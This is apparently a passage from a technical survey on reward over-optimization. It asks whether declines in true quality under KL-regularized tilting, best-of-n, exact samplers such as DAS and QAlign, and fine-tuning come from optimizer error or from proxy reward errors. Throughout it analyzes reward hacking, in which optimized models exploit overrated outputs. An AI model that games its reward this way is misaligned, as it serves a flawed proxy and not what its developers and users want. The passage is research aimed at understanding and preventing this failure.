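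None of these runs changed a model's weights, so unstable training and unreliable gradients cannot explain the declines. Best-of-Poisson's sampling error is also too small to explain a large decline. The remaining explanation is that the proxy overrates some outputs that the base model sometimes produces.

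## Which reward errors does exact sampling amplify?

Some proxy errors do little damage under an exact sampler, while others grow far beyond their original frequency. To tell them apart, write the proxy reward of each output as its true reward plus an error:

r = V + X

A reward error of X multiplies an output's odds relative to correctly scored outputs by exp(X/α). In the three-image example, the only error is +4 on the exploiting image. At α = 1, this multiplies the image's odds by about 55 and raises its probability from 0.3% to 13.2%. An error of −4 on the same image could have lowered its probability by at most 0.3 percentage points. Overrating a rare output therefore matters much more than underrating it.

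### Independent error

Suppose a faulty program adds a fixed random number to each output's score, with no regard to quality. Under the base model, V and X are then independent, so the probability of a pair of values (v, e) is p_V(v) × p_X(e). The tilt multiplies this by exp((v + e)/α), and the result splits into two factors:

[p_V(v) exp(v/α)/Z_V] × [p_X(e) exp(e/α)/Z_X]

This requires Z to be finite, in which case Z = Z_V × Z_X. The tilted distribution's factor for V is the distribution V would have if the true reward were used as the proxy at the same temperature, so the average true reward is as high as with a perfect proxy. The factor for X favors outputs whose errors raise their proxy reward, which does not affect quality but adds to the KL divergence.

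Normal distributions show the cost. Let V have mean 0 and variance 1, and let X have mean 0 and variance s². Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean by its variance divided by α and leaves the variance alone. This gives:

- average true reward: 1/α
- average error: s²/α
- KL divergence: (1 + s²)/(2α²)

Changing s changes the KL divergence but not the true reward. With a fixed KL budget ε, the average true reward is √(2ε/(1 + s²)), so an error with s = 2 leaves only 45% of the gain from a perfect proxy. An average true reward of 2 requires a KL divergence of 2 with a perfect proxy and 10 with this one. By the log N limit, a method that picks one of N draws would need at least 8 draws with the perfect proxy and at least about 22,000 with this one.

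### Error that depends on quality

Now let V and X be jointly normal with covariance c. The average true reward under the tilt becomes (1 + c)/α. A negative c shrinks the gain, but the true reward falls only if c is below −1. Since a covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations in absolute value, this requires s > 1, meaning the error must vary more than the true reward. With s = 2, the correlation between V and X must be below −0.5.

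The slope of true reward is its covariance with the proxy, so true reward falls whenever Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). Tilting a normal distribution does not change its covariances, so in this model true reward either rises forever or falls forever. For true reward to rise and then fall, as in the three-image example, the dependence between V and X must change with the temperature. In that example, Cov(V, X) drops below −Var(V) at α ≈ 1.47, where true reward peaks.

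An unbiased error can also limit true reward. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the true reward V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every value of V, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors.

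Kwa and colleagues consider only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and say that average true reward tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because within the noisy range a higher V makes it easier to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold. Their point still holds, since true reward would grow without limit if the error were the same size but independent. Under the exact tilt, average true reward also approaches 1 as λ grows. At λ = 3 it is 0.63, compared with 3 for a perfect proxy.

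### Heavy-tailed error

The main results of *Catastrophic Goodhart* concern how often extreme errors occur. A reward has a heavy upper tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt). Kwa and colleagues prove that if such a reward has a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base model, some distribution reaches the target within the limit.

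The proof takes the outputs with rewards above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Suppose the base model's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1:

- Giving rewards above 10,000 a total probability of 0.1%, instead of one in a trillion, raises the average by 15 at a KL divergence of about 0.020.
- Giving rewards above 1,000,000 a total probability of 0.001% also raises the average by 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

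For a normal reward with variance 1, the same increase would take a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

In the second case, 99.999% of the outputs come from nearly the same distribution as before, so the average true reward barely changes unless the true reward also has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They extend the proof to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

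If the reward has a heavy tail, an exact sampler has no tilted distribution to sample from, because Z is infinite. Z is at least exp(t/α) times the probability that the reward exceeds t, and with a heavy tail this product grows without limit as t increases, at every temperature. The result of a training run then depends on its dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely keep increasing both reward and KL divergence than settle on the nearly unchanged model in their proof.

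Capping a heavy-tailed error at some large value B restores the optimum. If the error is also independent of V, the factorization applies again, and at a fixed temperature (that is, a fixed penalty weight) the true reward is as high as with a perfect proxy. But the KL divergence due to the error grows without limit as B rises. A developer with a fixed KL budget must therefore keep raising the temperature, and the true reward falls back toward the base model's level.

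Kwa and colleagues also prove that, for light tails, average true reward grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero if V has no upper bound. The printed theorem omits the condition that X and V are independent, although the surrounding text assumes it. Without independence the theorem is false, since setting X = −2V makes the proxy −V. The theorem also needs Z to be finite at every temperature, which fails for exponential tails, although the paper's definition counts them as light. Under both conditions, the result follows from the factorization in one step.

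The tail matters in the same way when we keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the sum of two independent quantities is very large and one has a much heavier tail, nearly all of the sum usually comes from the heavier-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues show that, under slightly stronger tail conditions, the average true reward of the outputs kept approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises.

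Best-of-n has a well-defined output distribution even when Z is infinite, but heavy tails inflate its scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and heavy tails have θ below 1. The expected maximum of n draws can grow like (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 to 1,000 draws multiplies this expression by 1.7 for θ = 2 and by 9 for θ = 0.5.

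In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, had heavy-tailed scores. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for such a large divergence. These models are now old, and a search can't rule out rarer extremes.

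If the tails were light, heavy tails can't explain the over-optimization researchers were already seeing in language models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause.

Clipping the whole reward also keeps Z finite, but it is risky when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a trading system that would ignore very large gains and losses. Ordinary reward hacking can also still occur when the reward is bounded, as in the three-image example, where the proxy never exceeds 3.

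### Error on outputs the base model rarely produces

Developers usually check a proxy on outputs from the base model. How much can such a check guarantee about the tilted distribution? The average error after tilting is the base model's average of (p*/p) × X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_p*[X] ≤ √(E_p[(p*/p)²] × E_p[X²]) = √(C × mean squared error)

Here C is the coverage coefficient, the average of (p*/p)² under the base model. The mean squared error is also averaged under the base model. The left side is the expected overestimate, the average amount by which the proxy overstates the quality of the sampler's outputs.

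In the three-image example the mean squared error is 0.01 × 4² = 0.16:

| α | Coverage coefficient C | Upper bound | Actual overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 42.1 | 2.60 | 2.59 |
| Approaching 0 | 100 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The bound is loose for the base model and almost exact at α = 0.5. Cauchy–Schwarz gives equality when the probability ratio is proportional to the error, and strong tilting makes them nearly proportional by concentrating probability on the one overrated image. At α = 1, subtracting the bound from the average proxy reward of 0.74 guarantees a true reward of at least 0.08. The actual true reward is 0.208, which is higher than the base model's 0.180, but the guarantee is too low to rule out a drop below the base model.

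Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the shortfall in J, computed with the true reward, instead of the overestimate. Their bound is 1/(2α) times the variance of the error over base-model outputs, times the largest ratio of a tilted model's probability to the base model's. This maximum is taken over every tilt between the proxy's and the true reward's. For the three images at α = 1, the bound is 1.05 and the actual shortfall is 0.39.

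They also construct a proxy that looks accurate on ordinary outputs. One good output has a true reward of 0, and K bad ones have −1. The proxy gives the good output 0 and the bad ones a positive reward γ. If the base model produces a bad output once in 1,000 draws and γ = 1, the mean squared error is only 0.004. Yet bad outputs make up half of the tilted distribution at α ≈ 0.145 and 96% at α = 0.1. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that if experts label base-model samples and each label corrects only that output, catching the bad outputs takes on the order of 1,000 K ln K labels, where 1,000 is the inverse of the bad outputs' total probability.

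Gradient training can be much less sensitive to such errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning method, which makes an output more likely if its reward is above the current average. Each increase is proportional to the output's current probability, so an overrated output that starts out very rare barely gains probability. They prove that errors limited to sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect over a given training time. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty, and the cutoff for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially with training time. An exact sampler instead gives the rare output its full tilted probability at once.

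Shang and colleagues also find errors that help. Policy gradient can get stuck on a common but mediocre output, and underrating that output lets training move past it. An exact sampler can't get stuck, so it gains nothing from this. Raising the proxy reward of one output y by a small amount changes the sampler's average true reward at the rate

p*(y) × (V(y) − E_p*[V])/α

Underrating y therefore helps an exact sampler only if y is worse than the sampler's current average.

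### A limit for every algorithm

Could a cleverer method use the same proxy without suffering from its errors? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in the worst case none can. Their setting allows an algorithm to draw any number of outputs from the base model and to see each one's probability and proxy reward. They compare its average true reward, with no KL penalty, to that of a better distribution whose coverage coefficient is at most C. For every algorithm and every C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a true reward and a proxy with the given mean squared error for which the algorithm falls short by at least

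¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

A small example shows why computation can't help. Suppose the proxy gives every output a reward of 1, which is correct except for two outputs, A and B, that the base model produces 1% of the time each. Either A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, or the reverse. An algorithm can observe nothing that distinguishes the two cases, so whatever it does, its average true reward is at most 1 in one of them. A policy that always produces the better output would get 2, so the algorithm loses at least 1 in that case, because it lacks information about the reward and not because of optimizer error. That policy has a coverage coefficient of 100 and the proxy's mean squared error is 0.02, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.35 on the loss.

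The result concerns the worst case for each algorithm, and some algorithms do worse than the limit requires. The inequality behind the log N limit implies that best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of at most n, so its overestimate is at most √(n × mean squared error). Huang and colleagues show that its loss can grow at about this rate as n increases. For the exact tilt, the probability ratio can grow exponentially in 1/α.

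### Is KL regularization too weak?

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. Suppose a model gives 10% of its probability to an output that the base model produces once in a million draws, and scales down everything else equally. The KL divergence is only 1.06, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000. A KL penalty can therefore allow a model to shift probability onto outputs where the checks on the proxy provide very little evidence of its accuracy.

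An earlier paper by an overlapping team turns this weakness into a theorem. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider a reward model trained on n comparisons between base-model answers. For n = 100, their example has four answers:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
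| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any of the 100 comparisons. The data then fit both columns of rewards equally well, and training may produce the wrong one. At α = 0.109, the exact tilt produces the safe answer and the rare bad one each about half the time. Its average true reward is 0.25, half the safe answer's reward, and lower temperatures reduce it further.

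Raising the temperature to α = 0.22 mostly fixes this example, bringing the average to 0.42. The full proof therefore adds a second prompt, on which the learned reward is correct but the best answer is only slightly better than the rest. At a high temperature the model wastes that small advantage, and at a low one it exploits the error on the first prompt. At every temperature, the loss compared with always giving the safe answer is at least 1/16 or at least 0.043/ln n. Other penalties, such as chi-squared regularization, achieve a loss of order 1/√n on the same problem. Ignoring constant factors, 1/√n falls to 0.001 with a million comparisons, while 0.043/ln n falls that low only with about 6 × 10^18.

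The theorem is stated for a particular training method, direct preference optimization with an added imitation term, but it also applies to an exact sampler. The last step of the proof computes the average true reward of the tilted distribution itself, for the wrong learned reward and at each temperature, so the result doesn't depend on the network's limits or on incomplete training. The proof does rely on an unlucky dataset and on the worst choice between two rewards that fit equally well. The example also changes with n, the amount of data, so the theorem describes the hardest problem at each n rather than the progress of one model as its data grow.

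The exact tilt can also do badly on a single prompt, so using a different temperature for each prompt defeats the two-prompt construction but does not remove the problem. Suppose the base model gives a good answer half of the time, with a true reward of 0.05, and an exploiting answer once in a million draws, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. All other answers have a reward of 0, and the proxy has no other errors. The exact tilt does best at α ≈ 0.098, where it gives the good answer 61% of the time and its expected true reward is 0.019 lower than if it always gave that answer. This loss is about 14 times √(C × mean squared error), which is 0.0014 here because the mean squared error is 10⁻⁶ and always giving the good answer has a coverage coefficient of C = 2. At higher temperatures the sampler produces too many ordinary answers, and at lower ones the exploiting answer becomes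 too likely.

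## Why do samplers report less over-optimization than fine-tuning and best-of-n?

The best evidence that the optimizer causes over-optimization comes from papers that propose samplers. On images, DAS reached high proxy rewards without the loss of quality and variety that fine-tuned models showed. On text, QAlign kept improving with more computation after best-of-n had started to get worse. If a sampler and a fine-tuned model share a base model, reward and temperature, both have the same tilted distribution as their target. A difference between their outputs then can't come from the reward, so at least one of them must not match that distribution.

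This argument works only if the targets were the same. It also doesn't establish which method missed the target. In the three-image example, a generator that never finds the exploit has a higher true reward than an exact sampler, so a sampler can look better because it fails to reach the tilted distribution.

### DAS against fine-tuned image generators

Kim and colleagues ran their two-dimensional test on a small diffusion model trained on a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They tilted its distribution by simple formulas such as −X²/100 − Y², which favors clusters near the horizontal axis. The only goal was to match the tilted distribution, so reward misspecification played no part. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation (following the reward's gradient back to the weights) both missed clusters that DAS found, so optimizer error alone can reduce variety.

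They then used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, with two rewards: the LAION aesthetic score and PickScore. To detect over-optimization, they scored the images with two preference models that no method had optimized, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and measured variety in two ways. Fine-tuned models mostly combined high target scores with low variety and low held-out scores, while approximate guidance did the opposite. DAS did well on target scores, held-out scores and variety. With PickScore as the target, it raised PickScore from 0.220 to 0.256 and ImageReward from 0.41 to 1.06, while a measure of how much the images for a prompt differ fell only from 0.662 to 0.647.

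Most of the fine-tuning baselines had no KL penalty, so they weren't trained to match the tilted distribution. With perfect optimization, they would produce only the highest-scoring images, so their lack of variety doesn't show that the optimization failed. The relevant baseline is AlignProp, a direct backpropagation method, with a KL penalty added. It also had high target scores, low variety and low held-out scores.

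A second relevant comparison comes from an online test, in which each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times. The methods fitted a surrogate model to the answers, optimized the surrogate, queried the score on the new images and repeated. SEIKO, the existing method, optimizes the surrogate by fine-tuning with AlignProp and a KL penalty. Kim and colleagues replaced that step with DAS. They tried two kinds of surrogate, UCB and Bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty differently:

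| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

With the UCB surrogate, the two methods have nearly the same aesthetic score but very different ImageReward scores. SEIKO's pictures also had visibly distorted animals.

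### Did the methods have the same target?

In the Stable Diffusion comparison, Kim and colleagues report using the same KL coefficient α for AlignProp and DAS. Even with the KL penalty, AlignProp mostly produced unrecognizable images by the end of training, so they compared DAS with earlier checkpoints. Equal coefficients therefore don't imply equal optimization, because how strongly a checkpoint has optimized the reward also depends on when training stopped. The shared coefficient may also have suited DAS better, since they usually choose it by trying several values on DAS.

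They also didn't match the KL divergence that each method reached. Their plots compare held-out scores and variety at a given target reward, which is sensible for a user but can't show whether AlignProp collapsed because it failed at its objective or because the objective favored strange images. The second explanation is possible because the KL penalty was weak. For the aesthetic score they used α = 0.01, so a gain of one point outweighs any KL divergence below 100. For PickScore they used α = 0.0001, at which an advantage of 0.001 multiplies an image's odds by 22,000. Computing J for the collapsed model and for an earlier checkpoint would settle the matter. If J fell during the collapse, the training failed at its objective.

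The low temperatures also raise doubts about whether DAS reaches its target distribution. At α = 0.0001, an exact sampler would almost always return images whose PickScore is close to the best the base model can produce for the prompt. It could keep the base model's variety only if very many different images scored close to that maximum. DAS used 16 particles in the main comparison. When Kim and colleagues increased the number to as many as 128, both PickScore and the held-out HPSv2 kept improving, whereas the scores would have leveled off if the sampler had reached its target. The rise in HPSv2 suggests that DAS was not over-optimizing in this range, but it doesn't show what would happen closer to the target.

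In the online test, even the reward differed between methods, because each trained its surrogate on images it had generated itself. Kim and colleagues credit part of DAS's success to its more varied images, which produced a more robust surrogate, so DAS had a better proxy as well as a better sampler. The aesthetic score is the true reward that the surrogates approximate in this test, and SEIKO-UCB scored slightly higher on it than DAS-UCB.

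Like PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are proxies trained on human preferences, so all three may overrate the same features. An exploit that raises all three scores would look like an improvement. The gap between −0.31 and 1.25 is too large to dismiss for this reason, especially since the distortions are visible, but small differences between held-out scores are less reliable.

Some of Kim and colleagues' other results depend more on the reward than on the optimizer. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", they combined the aesthetic score with a measure of how well the image matched the prompt. With the same sampler, DAS, the images consistently included the dog only when the aesthetic score had a weight below 0.9. When they rewarded small JPEG files instead, DDPO, a reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty, reduced the average size from 116 to 84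 kilobytes, and DAS reduced it to 71. Images from both methods matched the prompt as well as the base model's did, and one measure of variety was 0.62 for both. For that reward, fine-tuning showed little sign of the damage it did with the aesthetic score.

### Samplers can over-optimize too

DAS uses tempering to weaken guidance early in sampling. With it, four or eight particles were enough for high aesthetic and ImageReward scores. A similar sampler without tempering over-optimized the aesthetic score even with 32 particles, as its low ImageReward score showed.

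Tempering changes only the intermediate distributions, so both samplers would converge to the same tilted distribution with unlimited particles. Their difference at 32 particles therefore comes from optimizer error in at least one of them. The error is more likely in the untempered sampler, because early guidance based on bad predictions can push every particle toward unnatural images, and resampling can only choose among existing particles. Kim and colleagues also found that tempering kept partial images closer to those the base model normally produces.

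This supports the view that a poor optimizer can cause over-optimization, but it undercuts the idea that sampling prevents it, since asymptotic exactness did not prevent it at a practical number of particles. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) makes a broader criticism of test-time methods that sample or maximize the tilted distribution directly over pixels or their compressed representation. It argues that these spaces have so many dimensions and so little structure that a method can raise the reward through meaningless noise, and proposes adjusting the model's text input instead.

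### QAlign against voting and best-of-n

Faria and Smith tested QAlign mainly on questions with checkable answers, so they could use accuracy as the true reward and did not need a second preference model. Their general test used an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family and a reward model from the same family. With 1,024 samples per question, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH500 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux |
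|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 67.1 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO model with majority voting | 65.6 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 76.2 | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Majority voting | 62.3 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 59.4 |
| Weighted majority voting | 59.2 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 62.2 |
| Best-of-n | 53.5 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and TruthfulQA contains misleading questions. Majority voting and QAlign both select the most common answer, or the most typical text on IFEval, but majority voting uses ordinary samples from the base model and ignores the reward.

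QAlign beats best-of-n by 13.6 points on average, but it also votes over its samples. Voting over base-model samples, without using a reward, beats best-of-n by 8.8 points. The remaining 4.8 points are a better estimate of what QAlign gains from the reward.

Voting can hide exploitation because it removes any answer that isn't the most common. In the three-image example at λ = 1, an exact sampler produces the exploiting image in 13.2% of single draws, but a vote over many draws would return the ordinary image every time. Above λ ≈ 1.47, the exploiting image becomes the most common, and the vote would return it every time. Accuracy after voting therefore doesn't measure how often a single draw from QAlign exploits the reward.

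The comparison with weighted majority voting is more informative. That method draws from the base model and weights each answer's vote by exp(r/α), so with unlimited samples it approaches a vote over the same tilted distribution that QAlign targets. Both methods used the same reward model, yet their averages differ by 7.9 points, so at least one must have been far from its limit at 1,024 samples. Weighted voting can fail when the base model rarely produces high-reward answers, because a few samples then dominate the vote. Most of its deficit comes from IFEval, where it scores 23.1 points below unweighted voting. But QAlign's chain may not have converged either, and accuracy alone can't show which method is closer to the target.

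The DPO row is the only comparison with fine-tuning. Majority voting on answers from the DPO model, which was trained on 271,000 preference pairs, comes within 1.5 points of QAlign. Majority voting is slightly ahead on three of the five tests, and QAlign's lead comes mostly from TruthfulQA. Faria and Smith chose QAlign's temperature so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals, and did not match it to the strength of the DPO training. These results are therefore little evidence that fine-tuning over-optimized.

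Faria and Smith also trained a reward model specifically for mathematics and drew up to 4,096 answers per question. On GSM8K, best-of-n was briefly ahead of QAlign, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses. QAlign eventually matched majority voting there, which ignores the reward, so after voting the less reliable reward did no visible harm but brought no benefit.

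### Fixed and moving targets

Faria and Smith explain these curves by how extra computation affects each method. QAlign has a fixed temperature, so running more steps brings it closer to a single distribution. In best-of-n, increasing n acts like lowering the temperature, which is roughly proportional to 1/√(ln n).

The three-image example shows how much protection a fixed target gives. The table compares the average true reward of soft best-of-n, whose target is fixed, with that of best-of-n:

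| Draws | Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | Soft best-of-n, λ = 2 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.22 | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 | −0.42 | −1.00 |

True reward rises and then falls in every column. With ten draws, soft best-of-n usually has a good image to choose and none that exploits the reward model. More draws bring it closer to the tilted distribution, where exploits are more common. A fixed target limits this decline but does not prevent it, and the developer sets the limit by choosing the temperature.

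QAlign's steady improvement is thus evidence that its target distribution, after voting, was no worse than the distributions the chain passed through on the way to it. With a lower temperature or a worse reward model, more computation could have reduced its accuracy.

Without a KL penalty, the distribution that fine-tuning produces also depends on how long training runs. The simplest case is natural policy gradient, an idealized training method that changes each output's log probability at the rate r(x) − E_q[r], where E_q[r] is the model's current average reward. The tilted distribution follows the same equation as λ increases, so training from the base model for time t produces the tilted distribution with λ = t. The stopping time therefore sets the temperature, and training longer has the same effect as lowering it. Real training only approximates this, but the equivalence explains why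 the result of comparing a sampler with an unpenalized model depends so heavily on which checkpoint is used.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning in 2022

An early experiment compared two optimizers on the same proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments. They then optimized the proxies with best-of-n and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fitted the change in true reward:

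- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked more alike. Reinforcement learning had a lower true reward than best-of-n at first, but a higher peak.

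This counts against the view that optimizer error causes over-optimization. At equal proxy reward, a policy with more KL divergence from the base model is further from the tilted distribution, so it has more optimizer error. Reinforcement learning therefore had more optimizer error than best-of-n, yet it reached the higher peak. The models are now old, and these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the result is a counterexample and not a general rule.

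Gao and colleagues also tried several KL penalties. At a given KL divergence, a penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the true reward. Its effect on true reward resembled early stopping, as the natural policy gradient calculation would suggest. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert, however, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence.

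### Does mode-seeking explain the loss of variety?

Kim and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's over-optimization to the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning minimizes the reverse, or mode-seeking, KL divergence, KL(q‖p*), which penalizes a model only slightly for missing part of the target. The forward, or mode-covering, KL divergence, KL(p*‖q), becomes infinite if the model misses any part of the target.

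Both divergences are zero only when q equals p*, so the direction of the KL would make no difference with perfect optimization and a flexible enough network. Mode-seeking can therefore explain only how imperfect training fails to reach p*.

Even then, the direction of the KL divergence may not be the main cause. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues returned to the Gaussian clusters and trained four networks to minimize the reverse KL. They varied whether training began from the pretrained model or from random weights, and whether the network's design included the gradient of the target's log density. Only the network with random initial weights and the added gradient found every cluster. Since all four had the same objective, reverse KL alone can't explain why the other three missed clusters. Kim and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is more prone to collapse because at first it generates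 only from the pretrained distribution. DAS was still closer to the target than the network that found every cluster.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the problem to the target. They argue that whether the optimum covers many kinds of output depends mainly on the penalty's strength and on how differences in reward compare with differences in base probability. By the odds formula, an exact optimizer can produce very little variety when the penalty is weak, or when rewards are equal but base probabilities are not. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, a coefficient of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution, though the effect depends on the reward's scale.

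*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the base model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is right, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. At α = 0.01, if an image scores one point below another, its odds relative to the other image fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so users would effectively never see it.

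The two explanations are compatible, and they apply to different experiments. In the Gaussian test, the target visibly had several clusters, so the fine-tuned models' failure to find them was optimizer error. For Stable Diffusion at a very low temperature, nobody knows how varied the target is. If GX-Chen and colleagues are right about such temperatures, DAS's samples may be varied partly because DAS did not reach its target.

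Other proposed remedies change the objective, not just the optimizer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL when language models improve on a single attempt but get worse when given several, and they recommend penalties based on other divergences. A different penalty generally has a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that even replacing reverse KL with forward KL changes the target, and that the new target need not cover more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. Its solution is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability.

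The same question arises with Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, who call mode-seeking the root cause of reward hacking in image generators. In their toy test, a standard reinforcement learning method collapsed to one cluster even with a KL penalty, while their method, TMPO, covered all the rewarded clusters. They then trained FLUX.1-dev, a much newer generator than Stable Diffusion v1.5, to render text:

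| Model | Text accuracy (target) | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.591 | 21.97 | −0.040 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.940 | 21.37 | −0.092 |
| TMPO | 0.935 | 22.31 | 0.110 |

Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method for this type of generator. At nearly the same text accuracy, TMPO had better held-out scores than Flow-GRPO and a higher value on the variety measure, meaning its images were more varied. TMPO generates 27 images for a prompt in each round and trains the model toward making each image's probability among them proportional to exp(λr). This target leaves out the base model's probability, so two images with equal rewards should become equally likely even if the base model strongly prefers one. That removes the bias GX-Chen and colleagues describe, so the gain in variety may come from the new target as much as from better coverage of it.

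*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* comes closer to testing the optimizer. Its method searches for varied, high-reward samples at generation time and then trains the model on them. If a model trained this way kept the variety of the search, that would show that updating weights does not destroy variety in general, and the way the training signal reaches the weights would be the more likely cause of the loss.

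### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would vary the optimizer and the reward independently, and would need a known true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer a good starting point in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. From these answers they made as many as 300,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the amount of preference data separately from the KL budget, for both best-of-n and tilting.

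In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and K is the KL budget, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for every way of using the data. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the second term is 6.4, so a KL budget above 6.4 cannot raise the limit on what any optimizer can achieve. The experiments of Aouad and colleagues fit the predicted square-root pattern closely. They do not include a fine-tuned model, which is the missing part of the comparison.

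The fine-tuned model and the sampler should share a base model, a reward and a temperature, and the tilted distribution should be the optimum of the training objective. For diffusion models, this requires a memoryless noise schedule or an optimized starting distribution. Researchers should train until J stops improving and evaluate single draws, without voting.

They also need an exact sampler, which is feasible at moderate temperatures. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, rejection sampling at α = 0.2 needs an average of at most e⁵ ≈ 148 draws per output, which is practical for a modest language model or image generator. At α = 0.1 the limit rises to about 22,000, so the experiment can't cover very strong optimization. Training the proxy on few comparisons would help, because over-optimization should then begin at higher temperatures.

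Four kinds of run, each repeated as the temperature falls, would separate the two causes:

| Run | Prediction if only optimizer error matters | Prediction if only reward misspecification matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the proxy | True reward eventually falls | True reward eventually falls |
| Exact sampling with the proxy | No fall | True reward eventually falls |
| Fine-tuning on the true reward | True reward eventually falls | No fall |
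| Exact sampling with the true reward | No fall | No fall |

The last row checks the experiment, since exact tilting by the true reward can never lower the average true reward. Most published comparisons focus on the first row, where the two explanations lead to the same prediction. The third row is easy to add and especially useful, because any damage there must come from the optimizer.

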